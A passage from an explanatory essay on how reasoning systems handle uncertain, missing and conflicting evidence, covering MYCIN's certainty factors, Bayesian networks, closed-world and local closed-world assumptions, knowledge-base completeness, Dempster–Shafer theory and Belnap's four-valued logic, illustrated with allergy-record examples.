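MYCIN's developers knew most of this. In January 1976, before Adams's paper was in print, Shortliffe wrote an internal memo with several of the same criticisms and five alternative models. He favored one that also used the starting probabilities. The team never built it, partly because it lacked time but mainly because the program was already making excellent decisions. The developers later examined Dempster–Shafer theory, which can leave part of a belief uncommitted, but did not add it to MYCIN.

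They argued that MYCIN needed to find drugs that covered every organism that might plausibly be responsible, not a single best diagnosis. In the meningitis session, two drugs covered all four suspected bacteria, so the ranking of the bacteria did not affect the prescription. The chains of rules were also short, and most conclusions came from a single rule, so the combining formula was little used.

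Clancey and Greg Cooper tested part of this argument in 1979. They took the ten cases from a formal evaluation of the meningitis rules and ran them again with rounded factors. MYCIN stored factors on a scale of 1,000 steps, and the experimenters divided it into ten, five, four, three or two intervals. With five intervals, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and they treated negative factors in the same way. They rounded only the factors in the rules, so intermediate results could still take any value. Then they checked whether the list of organisms or the therapy had changed:

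| Intervals | Same organisms and therapy | Different organisms, same therapy | Different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

With two intervals, the many rules at 0.2 dropped to 0 and those at 0.8 became certain. Nine of the ten lists of organisms changed, but seven patients would still have received the same drugs. The developers' explanation was that one drug often works against many organisms.

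The team had worried that experts would need to agree on whether a rule deserved 0.7 or 0.8, and the study is good evidence that they didn't have to. It is weaker evidence for the method itself, because it used only ten cases and compared the results with MYCIN's own earlier output, not with the right treatment. Rounding also did not change the combining formula, so any evidence counted three times would be counted three times in every run.

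Adams accepted that MYCIN worked despite his objections, and thought this was probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He expected the model to do worse in many other fields. MYCIN's developers agreed that there might be such fields, and that they would have had reason to distrust the highest certainty factor if the system had needed to name a single organism.

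### Why Bayesian networks replaced the method

Heckerman's main example is about a burglar alarm. Mr. Holmes gets a call from Dr. Watson, a practical joker, who reports that Holmes's alarm is ringing. Mrs. Gibbons, who drinks but is more reliable, confirms it. As evidence for the alarm, Watson's call has a certainty factor of 0.5 and Gibbons's has 0.9. The alarm has a factor of 0.99 as evidence for a burglary. The two calls combine to give 0.95 for the alarm, and multiplying that by 0.99 gives 0.94 for burglary.

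Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can set off the alarm, and the radio reports one. He should now worry less, because the earthquake explains the alarm. But a rule from earthquake to alarm raises the certainty factor for the alarm, and the rule from alarm to burglary then raises the factor for burglary. If the programmer adds a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, the factor for burglary falls even when nobody has called, although in that case the earthquake doesn't make a burglary less likely. To get every case right, the programmer would need a separate rule for each combination of calls and news.

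A Bayesian network, which Heckerman calls a belief network, describes the situation from causes to effects. Each event is a point in a diagram, and arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from alarm to each of the calls, and from earthquake to the news. The builder gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The alarm has four such numbers, including 0.95 for a burglary without an earthquake and 0.2 for an earthquake without a burglary. The program can then calculate the probability of any event, whatever Holmes has observed. With Heckerman's numbers, the two methods compare as follows:

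| What Holmes has heard | Certainty factor for burglary | Probability of burglary in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.01% |
| Both calls | 0.94 | 0.16% |
| Both calls and the news of an earthquake | 0.99 | 0.06% |

After the calls, the two methods agree. In the network, the calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, and a likelihood ratio of 16 converts to a certainty factor of 0.94. A burglary is still very unlikely because burglaries are rare. After the news, the certainty factor moves in the wrong direction.

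Networks also remove much of the original problem of missing data. Six yes-or-no events have 64 combinations, so a full table of their probabilities needs 63 numbers, while this network needs 12. By leaving out an arrow between two events, the builder makes a claim about independence that a colleague can see and dispute. The direction of the arrows also helps, because physicians find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease, partly because the second figure depends on how common each disease is. MYCIN's rules mostly required the harder estimate.

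Shortliffe himself came to support the change. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman conclude that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors and are a promising basis for practical expert systems. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, a 1999 commentary on the original paper, called MYCIN a forerunner of these networks, which had by then proved rigorous and efficient.

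### Questions outside the program's subject

A network still assigns probabilities only to the possibilities that someone has put into it. Holmes's network gives the alarm a 1% chance of ringing when there is neither a burglary nor an earthquake. That number covers every other cause, such as a faulty wire or a cat, so Holmes can't use the network to work out which of them set off the alarm.

MYCIN had the same limitation, without the 1%. It used certainty factors to compare the organisms on a fixed list. The 1975 version based these on 65 attributes of patients, cultures, organisms and drugs. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption" that the attributes covered everything clinically relevant. If a relevant fact was not among them, its absence did not lower any certainty factor.

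Critics call expert systems brittle because they tend to fail without warning just outside their subject. McCarthy's hypothetical cholera patient illustrates this. MYCIN treated any answer as certain unless the physician marked it otherwise, so a laboratory report of cholera bacteria would get a certainty factor of 1, the highest possible. More evidence about the organism would not help, because the danger to the patient is the diarrhea, for which MYCIN offered no treatment.

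The rule that started every consultation carried a similar risk. Under this rule, MYCIN looked for organisms that required therapy and, if there were none, reported that the patient did not require therapy. A patient whose fever had a cause other than infection did not need antibiotics, but might have needed another treatment. The physician had to understand that the report covered only antibiotics, because nothing in MYCIN's rules or certainty factors recorded the limits of its medical knowledge.

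## The view that a system should record where its knowledge is complete

The last of the four views is that a system should also record where its knowledge is complete. Most knowledge bases are complete in some areas and patchy in others. A clinic may have asked Ben about every kind of allergy and still have no idea what he buys at the pharmacy. If its system answers "no" after every failed search, it will give the wrong answer about any drug he takes that nobody recorded. If it always answers "unknown" instead, it can't tell staff that he doesn't have a particular allergy, even though the nurse asked him about it.

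*Approximate Query Answering in Locally Closed Databases* gives a similar example involving telephone numbers. People know that 1234567 is not Bart Delvaux's number, though no entry records this, so "unknown" is too weak an answer. Since 1989, database researchers have proposed ways of treating only part of a database as complete, but the idea is older and comes from a study of how people reason.

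### "If it were so, I would know"

In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) wanted a computer to handle gaps in its knowledge the way people do. Their program, SCHOLAR, taught geography by asking and answering questions. They contrast geography with a catalogue of moon rocks. If the catalogue lists no basaltic rocks, it is sensible to answer "no" when asked whether the astronauts brought any back. But if SCHOLAR has no volcanoes stored for the United States, it should answer "I don't know".

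Some sets within geography are complete, however, such as the states on the Pacific coast. Since complete sets are rare, Collins and colleagues proposed marking only those. SCHOLAR stored Paraguay and Bolivia as Argentina's northern neighbors, with a mark that the list was complete, so it could reject Uruguay. Whether a set can be marked complete depends on how much the knower knows as well as on the world. Most American adults know all the states well enough to say that Moldavia isn't one, but they may not know whether it is a country.

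When a list of values wasn't marked as complete, SCHOLAR sometimes assumed that a single stored value was the only one. This gave the right answer for the language of Uruguay. People make the same assumption when they place Philadelphia in Pennsylvania and nowhere else, but there is also a Philadelphia in Mississippi.

If that didn't settle the question either, SCHOLAR could try what Collins and colleagues call a lack-of-knowledge inference. They took it from a conversation in which someone asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil. "Not particularly," the other person replied. He apparently had no memory of oil elsewhere, assumed that most countries don't produce it, and knew that it was important to Venezuela. He also knew things about the other countries that were less important than oil, so he concluded that he would have heard about their oil if they had any.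 He was wrong, because several of them were making money from it, though less than Venezuela.

SCHOLAR used the same method when a student asked about rubber in Guyana. It answered "no" more confidently the more it had stored about Guyana's farm products and the more prominent rubber was in its entries for Peru and Colombia, which grew it.

Bayes' theorem shows what the inference depends on. Let r be the share of true facts of some kind that a search would find, and suppose that the knowledge base contains no false entries. An empty search then has a probability of 1 − r if the fact is true and 1 if it is false, so

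```
odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − r)
```

Suppose one patient in ten is allergic to penicillin. If the clinic's records contain 95% of these allergies, an empty record lowers the probability of an allergy from 10% to about 0.6%. If they contain only 30%, the probability is still about 7%. Concluding from an empty record that a patient has no allergy is strictly sound only if the records contain every allergy. Under the closed-world assumption, all records are treated as complete in this way. Under the open-world assumption, nothing is assumed about how complete they are, so an empty search supports no conclusion.

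People seem to judge r by how memorable the fact is and how well informed the person is. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, gave 14 students short stories and asked them to rate how likely an event was, from -5 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). In one story, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but no robin, and the question is whether she has seen a robin and forgotten it. The average rating was 1.26 when the story didn't say what the person remembered, and -0.78 when the person did not remember the event. It fell to -1.46 if that person was an expert, but was close to neutral, at -0.10, for a novice. For memorable events the average fell from 2.39 to -0.97, and for less memorable ones only from 0.12 to -0.59.

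These ratings show what people infer but don't measure how often they are right. In a second experiment, Gentner and Collins tested whether people judge their own expertise by how many similar facts they can recall, which is close to what SCHOLAR did. The results ruled that out, and the study didn't establish how people decide that they would have known.

### Moore's older brother

Robert Moore believed that he had no older brother, although his parents had never told him so and he had not pieced it together from other evidence. He believed that if he had one, he would know about it, and he knew of none. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, built a logic for such arguments and called it autoepistemic logic, meaning a logic of reasoning about one's own beliefs. It adds an operator L to ordinary logic. The statement LP is true if P is among the reasoner's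 beliefs, which turns the argument into three lines:

```
if brother, then L brother     premise
not L brother                  "brother" is not among his beliefs
not brother                    conclusion
```

Moore contrasts this with default reasoning. If he believed that most MIT graduates are eldest sons, he could conclude that he was probably one too, since he had gone to MIT. That conclusion could be false even if the belief about MIT graduates was true, but the conclusion about the brother can be false only if its premise is. In a knowledge base, the risk of error then lies in a premise that people can read and dispute. A designer can assert the premise for brothers and leave it out for second cousins, whereas the closed-world assumption applies it to every basic fact.

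If Moore learned of an older brother, "L brother" would become true and the argument would no longer work. The discovery would also show that his premise had been false.

The assumption can cause trouble when the reasoner has partial information. In autoepistemic logic, a stable expansion is a set of beliefs that a fully self-aware reasoner could hold on the basis of the premises. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) gives the two conditions for stability: if a fact is in the set, so is the statement that the reasoner believes it, and if a fact is not in the set, the set contains the statement that the reasoner does not believe it. Some sets of premises have exactly one stable expansion, while others have several or none.

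If a doctor's note says that Carla is allergic to amoxicillin or ibuprofen, and the clinic asserts that it would know of either allergy, there are two stable expansions. In the first, the reasoner does not believe that she is allergic to ibuprofen, so it concludes that she isn't, and the note then implies that she is allergic to amoxicillin. In the second, the same argument with the drugs swapped implies that she is allergic to ibuprofen. The logic avoids Reiter's contradiction but yields two definite diagnoses and no way to choose between them. The clinic should drop its assertion, because the note is itself evidence that the clinic doesn't know all of Carla's allergies.

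### "Is it true?" and "Do you know whether it is true?"

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a query language with a similar operator, K. The statement KP is true if P follows from the knowledge base. A user can therefore ask about the world ("P?") or about the knowledge base ("KP or K not P?", which means "Do you know whether P?").

Suppose the clinic has an entry for Ana's penicillin allergy, a test result showing that Dan does not have one, and the note about Carla. It has Ben's latex allergy on file but has not yet asked him about other allergies.

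| Query | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is Ana allergic to penicillin? | yes |
| Do you know whether Ana is allergic to penicillin? | yes |
| Is Dan allergic to penicillin? | no |
| Do you know whether Dan is allergic to penicillin? | yes |
| Is Ben allergic to penicillin? | unknown |
| Do you know whether Ben is allergic to penicillin? | no |
| Is Carla allergic to amoxicillin or ibuprofen? | yes |
| Is there a drug that you know Carla is allergic to? | no |

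A question about the knowledge base has a yes or no answer even when the answer to the matching question about the world is "unknown", because it only concerns what follows from the entries. The last two rows differ in the position of K. The knowledge base implies that some drug is to blame, but it doesn't imply this of any particular drug. A program that prescribes painkillers needs the answer about particular drugs, and one that decides whom to send for allergy tests needs both answers.

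The language can also express the question "Is every allergy that Ben has one that you know of?" To answer yes, a system needs a statement that its knowledge of Ben's allergies is complete.

### Complete allergies beside incomplete medications

*Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) presents a practical way for a software robot to store such statements. The robot carries out tasks by issuing Unix commands. After `ls -a` lists the files in the directory /tex, the robot knows which files are there and that there are no others. It can't store the second fact as a separate denial for each absent file, since there are infinitely many possible file names.

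It therefore keeps two databases. One holds facts, each marked true or false. The other holds statements of the form LCW(P), for "local closed world". LCW(P) means that, however we fill in the variables in P, if the result is true in the world, it is in the database of facts. To look up a basic fact, the robot follows three steps:

1. If the fact is in the first database, return its stored value, true or false.
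2. If it isn't, check whether the second database implies that facts of this kind are complete. If so, return false.
3. Otherwise, return unknown.

Suppose a nurse works through a full allergy questionnaire with Ben, and latex is still the only entry. She marks his allergy list complete. She also lists ibuprofen under his medications, but she doesn't mark that list complete because he mentioned "something from my brother-in-law".

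```
allergic(Ben, latex)
takes(Ben, ibuprofen)

LCW( allergic(Ben, x) )
```

| Query | In the database of facts? | Declared complete? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| allergic(Ben, latex) | yes | not needed | yes |
| allergic(Ben, penicillin) | no | yes | no |
| takes(Ben, ibuprofen) | yes | not needed | yes |
| takes(Ben, warfarin) | no | no | unknown |

Under the closed-world assumption, the system would have answered "no" to the last query, and a doctor might then have prescribed a drug that is dangerous with warfarin. Under the open-world assumption, it would have answered "unknown" to the penicillin query. Reiter's airline clerk can use the same device to mark the schedule complete except for the Vancouver–Chicago route.

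*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test for language models, uses a version of the procedure that first derives everything the rules yield and then checks whether the relation in the query is on a list of complete ones. Under that version, a complete allergy list does not settle whether Ben should avoid amoxicillin, because "avoid" is a different relation and must also be declared complete. Clark's completion would give the answer "no", because it treats an allergy as the only reason to avoid the drug. Ben may have another reason, such as a kidney problem, so the stricter version is safer.

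A system can also use a record of completeness to decide when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues describe a search for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco under $80. If the airline's own list is complete and contains no such fare, calling a travel agent wastes time. A robot that can't record that the list is complete may try every agent in every telephone directory, some of them more than once. In their experiments, recording completeness substantially improved the robot's performance by preventing redundant searches.

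The robot had to update the statements as it worked. If it compressed a file, the file's length became unknown, so it no longer knew all the lengths in that directory. Moving in a new file of unknown length had the same effect. Moving a file out left its knowledge complete, and deleting every file gave it complete knowledge of the contents even if it had none before. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, 1997) describes a fast method for drawing such conclusions and keeping them up to date. The method is sound, meaning the robot never concludes "no" without justification as long as its information about the world is correct.

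*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "no" as justified when the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. A full index of the papers in a conference's main track, for example, can't show that no paper in any track had a certain title. Similarly, Ben's questionnaire may list every allergy he knows about, but a doctor who asks whether penicillin will harm him is also asking about any allergies he hasn't discovered yet.

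### Wikidata, completeness statements and web ontologies

Wikidata is a free knowledge base that volunteers edit. A missing statement in it has no fixed meaning, but editors can use two special markers. In a person's entry, "no value" under "child" means that the person had no children, while "unknown value" means that the person had a child whom the editors cannot identify. These markers resemble the two marks that Codd proposed for databases.

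Neither marker can show whether a person's two listed children are the only ones. An editor can record this by filling in "number of children". If the number is two, a system can answer "no" when asked whether anyone else is the person's child. If it is three, one child is missing from the list, and the right answer is "unknown".

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-world Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2024) surveys such statements about number along with general completeness statements, which declare that the data contain everything meeting some condition. A hospital could declare its allergy table complete for ward 3. A system can then list the ward's patients with a latex allergy and add that there are no others, whereas a list for the whole hospital needs a warning that there may be more. The declaration matters most for a query containing "not". A list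 of patients *without* a latex allergy is reliable for ward 3, but elsewhere it may include people whose allergy nobody entered.

Web ontologies, which define the terms and rules that websites and databases share, start from the open-world assumption. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) explains that a statement can be true in every world that fits the ontology, in none, or in only some, in which case the ontology leaves it undetermined. The assumption suits the web, where nobody controls all the data, but it makes it hard to state that there are none of something.

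*From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes the problem in a knowledge graph (a knowledge base that links entities by named relations) about biodiversity research. When scientists filled in forms about their publications, they could answer "none" to the question of which groups of organisms they had studied. The graph represented "none" by leaving out the link, but under the open-world assumption, a missing link means that they may still have studied some. The project ran out of time to find a suitable solution. OWL, the standard web ontology language, can state that a publication studied "at most zero" groups, but someone has to generate that statement for every "none".

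Counting is also harder in OWL because the language does not assume that different names refer to different individuals. If an ontology limits a person to two children and the data list three, an OWL reasoner infers that two of the names refer to the same child, unless someone has declared all three to be different. Many data systems therefore reason under the open-world assumption but check incoming data under the closed-world assumption, so a missing required field counts as an error.

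Programs that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs often fail to distinguish false statements from unknown ones. According to *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, standard training takes its false examples from both contradictory and undetermined statements. The same confusion can affect tests. In an example from *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), a program ranks answers to "What is located in Quebec?" and puts the town of Rosemère in 146th place. The knowledge graph already lists 137 of the 145 answers above it as true, so the town is ninth once those are excluded. Seven of the remaining eight are also in Quebec but missing from the graph, so a fair test would rank Rosemère second.

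### Who vouches for completeness?

The main objection to this view is that someone has to declare each list complete, and the declaration can be wrong or go out of date. A missing declaration does limited damage, since the system returns "unknown" where it could have returned "no". A false one is worse, because the system then answers "no" about everything missing from the list. The nurse who marks Ben's allergies complete is stating that he isn't allergic to thousands of other substances, most of which neither of them thought about.

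Even a correct declaration may not last. If Ben reacts to an antibiotic on holiday, his list becomes incomplete without any change to the clinic's records. Golden and colleagues assumed that nothing changes without the robot knowing, or at least that the world changes more slowly than the robot works. In practice they relaxed this assumption by giving the robot's beliefs, including those about completeness, an expiration time. A clinic could likewise let the completeness mark on Ben's list expire after a year. The penicillin query would then return "unknown", and a nurse would ask him again. Someone still has to choose the period, and if Ben has a reaction the week after the questionnaire, his list will be wrongly marked complete until the mark expires.

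A declaration of completeness is most trustworthy when it comes from the process that produced the data, such as an airline's schedule or the output of `ls -a`. Much of Wikidata has no such source. Volunteers add what interests them, and completeness is by far the most studied aspect of its quality, according to the research that *SQuIREL* (2026) summarizes.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate completeness from the data. A tool called Recoin compares an entry with similar ones, finds the five most common properties that they have and it lacks, and subtracts the average frequency of those properties from 1. If an entry for a politician lacks five properties that 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of politicians' entries have, its completeness is 30%. The missing properties give editors a useful list of what to look for, but the score depends on what other editors have entered. If nobody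 records politicians' allergies, an entry loses no points for omitting them, and the entry of a politician who never married can lose points for not listing a spouse.

Another approach estimates how many members of a class are missing altogether. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of ways to measure Wikidata's gaps, lists a 2019 paper on such estimators. The simplest version comes from biologists who count animals by catching, marking and releasing them, then catching another batch. Suppose one source lists 80 of a country's hospitals, a second lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The second source lists 48 of the first one's 80 hospitals, or 60%. If its 60 hospitals are also 60% of all those in the country, there must be 100. Together the two sources list 92, so about eight are missing.

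The calculation assumes that the sources are independent. If both copied from the same government website, they would overlap heavily and the estimate would come out too low, so the list would look more complete than it is. An estimate also supplies a value for r in the formula above, but it can't justify a flat "no" as the nurse's declaration can. If the combined list holds 92% of hospitals, failing to find one cuts the odds that it exists to 8% of what they were, provided that it was as likely as any other to be listed. Small rural hospitals were probably less likely to be listed, so failing to find one is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

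## Can one value stand for both missing and conflicting evidence?

A system may be unable to answer because it has no evidence about a claim (a gap) or strong evidence on both sides (a conflict). Many systems return the same value in both cases. In MYCIN, for example, a certainty factor of 0 could mean either. A cell in SQL holds only one value, so a clerk with two contradictory letters has to choose between them or enter a null.

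A doctor would act differently in the two cases. If nobody has asked Ben about allergies, the doctor can ask him. If a hospital letter reports a reaction to penicillin and his family doctor's notes contradict it, the doctor should find out whether the letter is about the same Ben and whether the hospital confirmed the cause. The doctor may also send him for a test, and one of the records may need correcting.

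A single value is sometimes enough. If Ben needs an antibiotic tonight, a careful doctor will avoid penicillin whether the evidence about his allergy is missing or conflicting. Both situations lead to the same choice if they make the allergy 50% probable and the choice depends only on that probability. The difference matters when someone has to decide what to find out next, or which source to stop trusting.

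### Dempster–Shafer theory: putting belief on sets

MYCIN's developers knew about this weakness of certainty factors. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, proposed replacing MYCIN's combining formula with a theory that Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book. The theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. It then divides a total of 1, called mass, among single answers and sets of answers.

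In their example, a patient has jaundice caused by hepatitis, cirrhosis, a gallstone or pancreatic cancer. One finding suggests a problem inside the liver, which supports hepatitis or cirrhosis without favoring either. If the finding's strength is 0.6, the set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets a mass of 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the set of all four diseases, because the finding gives no reason to assign it to a smaller set. With no evidence at all, the full set gets all the mass. A probability of 0.25 for each disease would not express this lack of evidence, since a doctor might also give those numbers after learning that the four diseases are equally common.

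Two figures summarize the evidence for any set A:

```
Bel(A) = total mass of all sets contained in A     (belief)
Pl(A)  = 1 − Bel(not A)                            (plausibility)
```

Belief is the mass that supports A, and plausibility is the mass that does not contradict A. The difference between them measures ignorance about A. It is 1 if there is no evidence and 0 if all the mass lies on single answers, as in ordinary probability.

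*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) explains the theory in terms of database queries. Suppose ten patients had reactions, and the substance column lists penicillin for four of them, "penicillin or ibuprofen" for three, and latex for three. Penicillin caused at least four of the reactions and at most seven, so the belief that it caused a given reaction is 0.4 and the plausibility is 0.7. Belief corresponds to the certain answers of a database with nulls, and plausibility to the possible answers.

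To combine two findings, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one by each mass from the other and gives the product to the diseases that the two sets share. Suppose a second finding counts against hepatitis with a strength of 0.7, which puts 0.7 on the other three diseases:

| | {cirrhosis, gallstone, cancer}: 0.7 | All four: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.6** | {cirrhosis}: 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.18 |
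| **All four: 0.4** | {cirrhosis, gallstone, cancer}: 0.28 | all four: 0.12 |

Neither finding singles out cirrhosis, but together they give it a belief of 0.42. A third finding supports hepatitis with a strength of 0.8. Some of the new products come from pairs of sets with no disease in common, such as {hepatitis} and {cirrhosis}. These products add up to 0.56, which Gordon and Shortliffe call K. Since exactly one disease must be present, the rule discards them and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, or 0.44, so that they again add up to 1. This step is called normalization.

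| Disease | Belief to plausibility after two findings | After three findings |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 to 0.30 | 0.55 to 0.68 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 to 1 | 0.19 to 0.45 |
| Gallstone | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.18 |

When two findings support the same single answer, Dempster's rule gives the same result as MYCIN's formula. But if one finding supports a claim with strength s and the other opposes it equally strongly, MYCIN returns 0, while Dempster's rule gives each side a belief of s/(1 + s). With strengths of 0.8, Ben's allergy would have a belief of 0.44 and a plausibility of 0.56. If nobody had asked him, the figures would be 0 and 1. Gordon and Shortliffe preferred this result because equal evidence on both sides should not have the same effect as no evidence.

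The interval distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, but it doesn't distinguish conflicting evidence from a known chance. If Ben had a well-established 50% risk of some inherited condition, his interval would be 0.5 to 0.5, very close to the one for the contradictory records. K, which is 0.64 for those records, would reveal the conflict, but normalization removes K from the result.

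The theory also required a lot of computation. Gordon and Shortliffe adapted a fast method for rules that support or oppose single organisms, but the sets that made the theory attractive, such as whole families of bacteria, would have made the computation grow exponentially. The theory also needs a list of answers that exclude each other, which is difficult when diseases can occur together. With 600 diseases, a list of every possible combination has 2^600 entries. Judea Pearl raises a more basic problem in his critique, *Reasoning with Belief Functions*. He grants that the theory describes evidence in rich detail but considers it a poor basis for decisions. An interval from 0.44 to 0.56, for example, does not settle whether to prescribe a drug that is worth the risk only below 0.5.

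### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, produced the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. In the version given in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, two doctors agree that a patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumor. One gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumor 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumor 0.01. Dempster's rule multiplies their figures:

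| | Concussion: 0.99 | Tumor: 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis: 0.99** | nothing in common: 0.9801 | nothing in common: 0.0099 |
| **Tumor: 0.01** | nothing in common: 0.0099 | tumor: 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999, so the rule divides the only remaining mass, 0.0001, by 0.0001. The result is 1, so under the rule the patient certainly has a tumor, although both doctors thought a tumor very unlikely.

Zadeh blamed normalization. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986) questioned in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* whether this step is valid, especially for ordinary probability distributions like those of the two doctors. Yen replied in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* with a different database model of the theory, in which masses are conditional on the evidence. Yen argued that Zadeh's doubts about combining evidence do not affect Dempster's rule in that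 model.

Another defense is that the rule's conclusion follows from what the doctors said. Each doctor gave the other's favored disease a plausibility of zero, which rules out both meningitis and concussion and leaves only a tumor. Ordinary probability theory gives the same result if we treat the opinions as independent evidence and the three diseases as equally likely beforehand. Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault therefore lies in how Zadeh modeled the situation.

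A small change to the numbers supports this defense. Suppose each doctor lowers 0.99 to 0.98 and gives the remaining 0.01 to the other's diagnosis. The rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 50% each and the tumor 0.5%. But this also shows that the method is fragile, because a shift of one percentage point by each doctor takes the tumor from certainty to 0.5%. Doctors can't estimate that precisely, and MYCIN's prescriptions had mostly stayed the same under much coarser rounding.

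Users can also discount each source according to its reliability before combining them. If we trust each doctor only 90%, a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to the full set of diseases. Meningitis and concussion then get 47% each and the tumor 1%, with 5% left uncommitted. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting based on prior information about reliability, but rejects discounting only after the result looks wrong.

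A combined result can be suspect even when K is low. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) discusses a case in which the second doctor has no influence on the result, whatever the level of conflict. Suppose one doctor puts 0.7 on meningitis and 0.3 on "meningitis or concussion", while the other puts 0.9 on a tumor and 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion". The combined result is exactly the first doctor's opinion, and it would be the same if the second doctor put only 0.1 on a tumor and 0.9 on "meningitis or concussion". Here too, the cause is an absolute exclusion, since the first doctor left no mass on any set that includes a tumor.

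Other theorists kept the multiplication but changed what happens to the conflicting products:

| Treatment of the conflicting 0.9999 | Result for Zadeh's patient |
|---|---|
| Discard it and scale up the rest (Dempster) | tumor: 1 |
| Give it to the full set of diseases | tumor: 0.0001; any of the three: 0.9999 |
| Keep it as a separate figure | tumor: 0.0001; conflict: 0.9999 |
| Give each product to the diseases that either doctor named (Dubois and Prade) | meningitis or concussion: 0.9801; tumor or one of the others: 0.0198; tumor: 0.0001 |

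Yager points out in *Normalization and the Representation of Nonmonotonic Knowledge in the Theory of Evidence* that Dempster's rule distributes the conflict among the remaining sets in proportion to their masses. Assigning the conflict to the full set of possibilities is more cautious, but *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) notes that this makes conflicting evidence equivalent to no information. Two confident doctors who disagree would then look almost the same as two doctors who had never examined the patient.

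Dubois and Prade's treatment gives the most useful answer here because it suggests that one of the two doctors is probably right. R Project's *Zadeh Example* models the case as a small network and reaches a similar conclusion with Dempster's own rule, keeping both main diagnoses plausible. *DSmT*, which presents a rival theory, objects to changing the model, arguing that Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original one open.

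A system could tell a gap from a conflict by keeping K as a separate figure beside the interval. But K is an imperfect measure of disagreement. If two doctors both consider the three diseases equally likely, they agree completely, yet K is 0.67 because two thirds of their products pair different diseases. A large K can also mean that both doctors are wrong because the true disease is missing from the list.

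### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a simpler way to keep gaps and conflicts apart. He imagined a computer that answers questions from a database fed by several sources, some of which may contradict each other. Antunes and Rodrigues (2024), in *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic*, describe the central idea as keeping positive and negative information independent. For each claim, the computer records whether any source has affirmed it and, separately, whether any source has denied it:

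| Sources about Ben's penicillin allergy | Told true? | Told false? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hospital letter | yes | no | True |
| Only the family doctor's notes | no | yes | False |
| Both | yes | yes | Both |
| Neither | no | no | None |

"True" here means that somebody has told the computer that Ben is allergic, not that he actually is. If both sources are on file, the doctor sees "Both" and knows to compare them.

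The computer calculates the values of compound statements from these pairs. NOT swaps the two entries. "P and Q" counts as told true if both parts do, and as told false if at least one part does. "P or Q" counts as told true if at least one part does, and as told false if both do. Suppose the value for penicillin is Both and the value for latex is None. The statement "Ben is allergic to penicillin and latex" is then False, because no source has affirmed the latex allergy and one has denied the penicillin allergy.

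Unlike in classical logic, a contradiction also doesn't imply every statement. A claim about Ana has its own pair of entries, so Ben's contradictory records don't affect it.

The four values have two orderings, which Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, calls the logical order and the information order:

```
logical order:       False  <  None, Both  <  True
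information order:   None   <  True, False <  Both
```

In the logical order, None and Both lie between False and True, and neither ranks above the other. In the information order, they are at opposite ends. MYCIN's scale from -1 to 1 has only the logical order, so missing and conflicting evidence can both score near 0. *Multi-valued logics* (Ginsberg, 1986) generalized Belnap's idea to systems with many more values, keeping one order for truth and another for how much the system knows.

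A system that merges sources can still lose the distinction between missing and conflicting evidence. Fitting's *Kleene's Logic, Generalized* describes two ways to combine values along the information order. One, called "consensus", keeps only what both sources agree on, and the other accepts everything from either source. For the hospital letter and the family doctor's notes, consensus gives None, and accepting everything gives Both. A clinic that imports only the facts its sources agree on would therefore record every conflict as missing evidence before a doctor could see it.

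Belnap's values don record how strong the evidence is. A childhood rash that Ben's mother half remembers counts as "told true", just as a positive skin test does. As a database takes in more sources, a single careless entry can change the value of a well-supported claim to Both. The logic is also truth-functional, like SQL's three-valued logic, so "Ben is allergic or he is not" has the value None if no source mentions the allergy.

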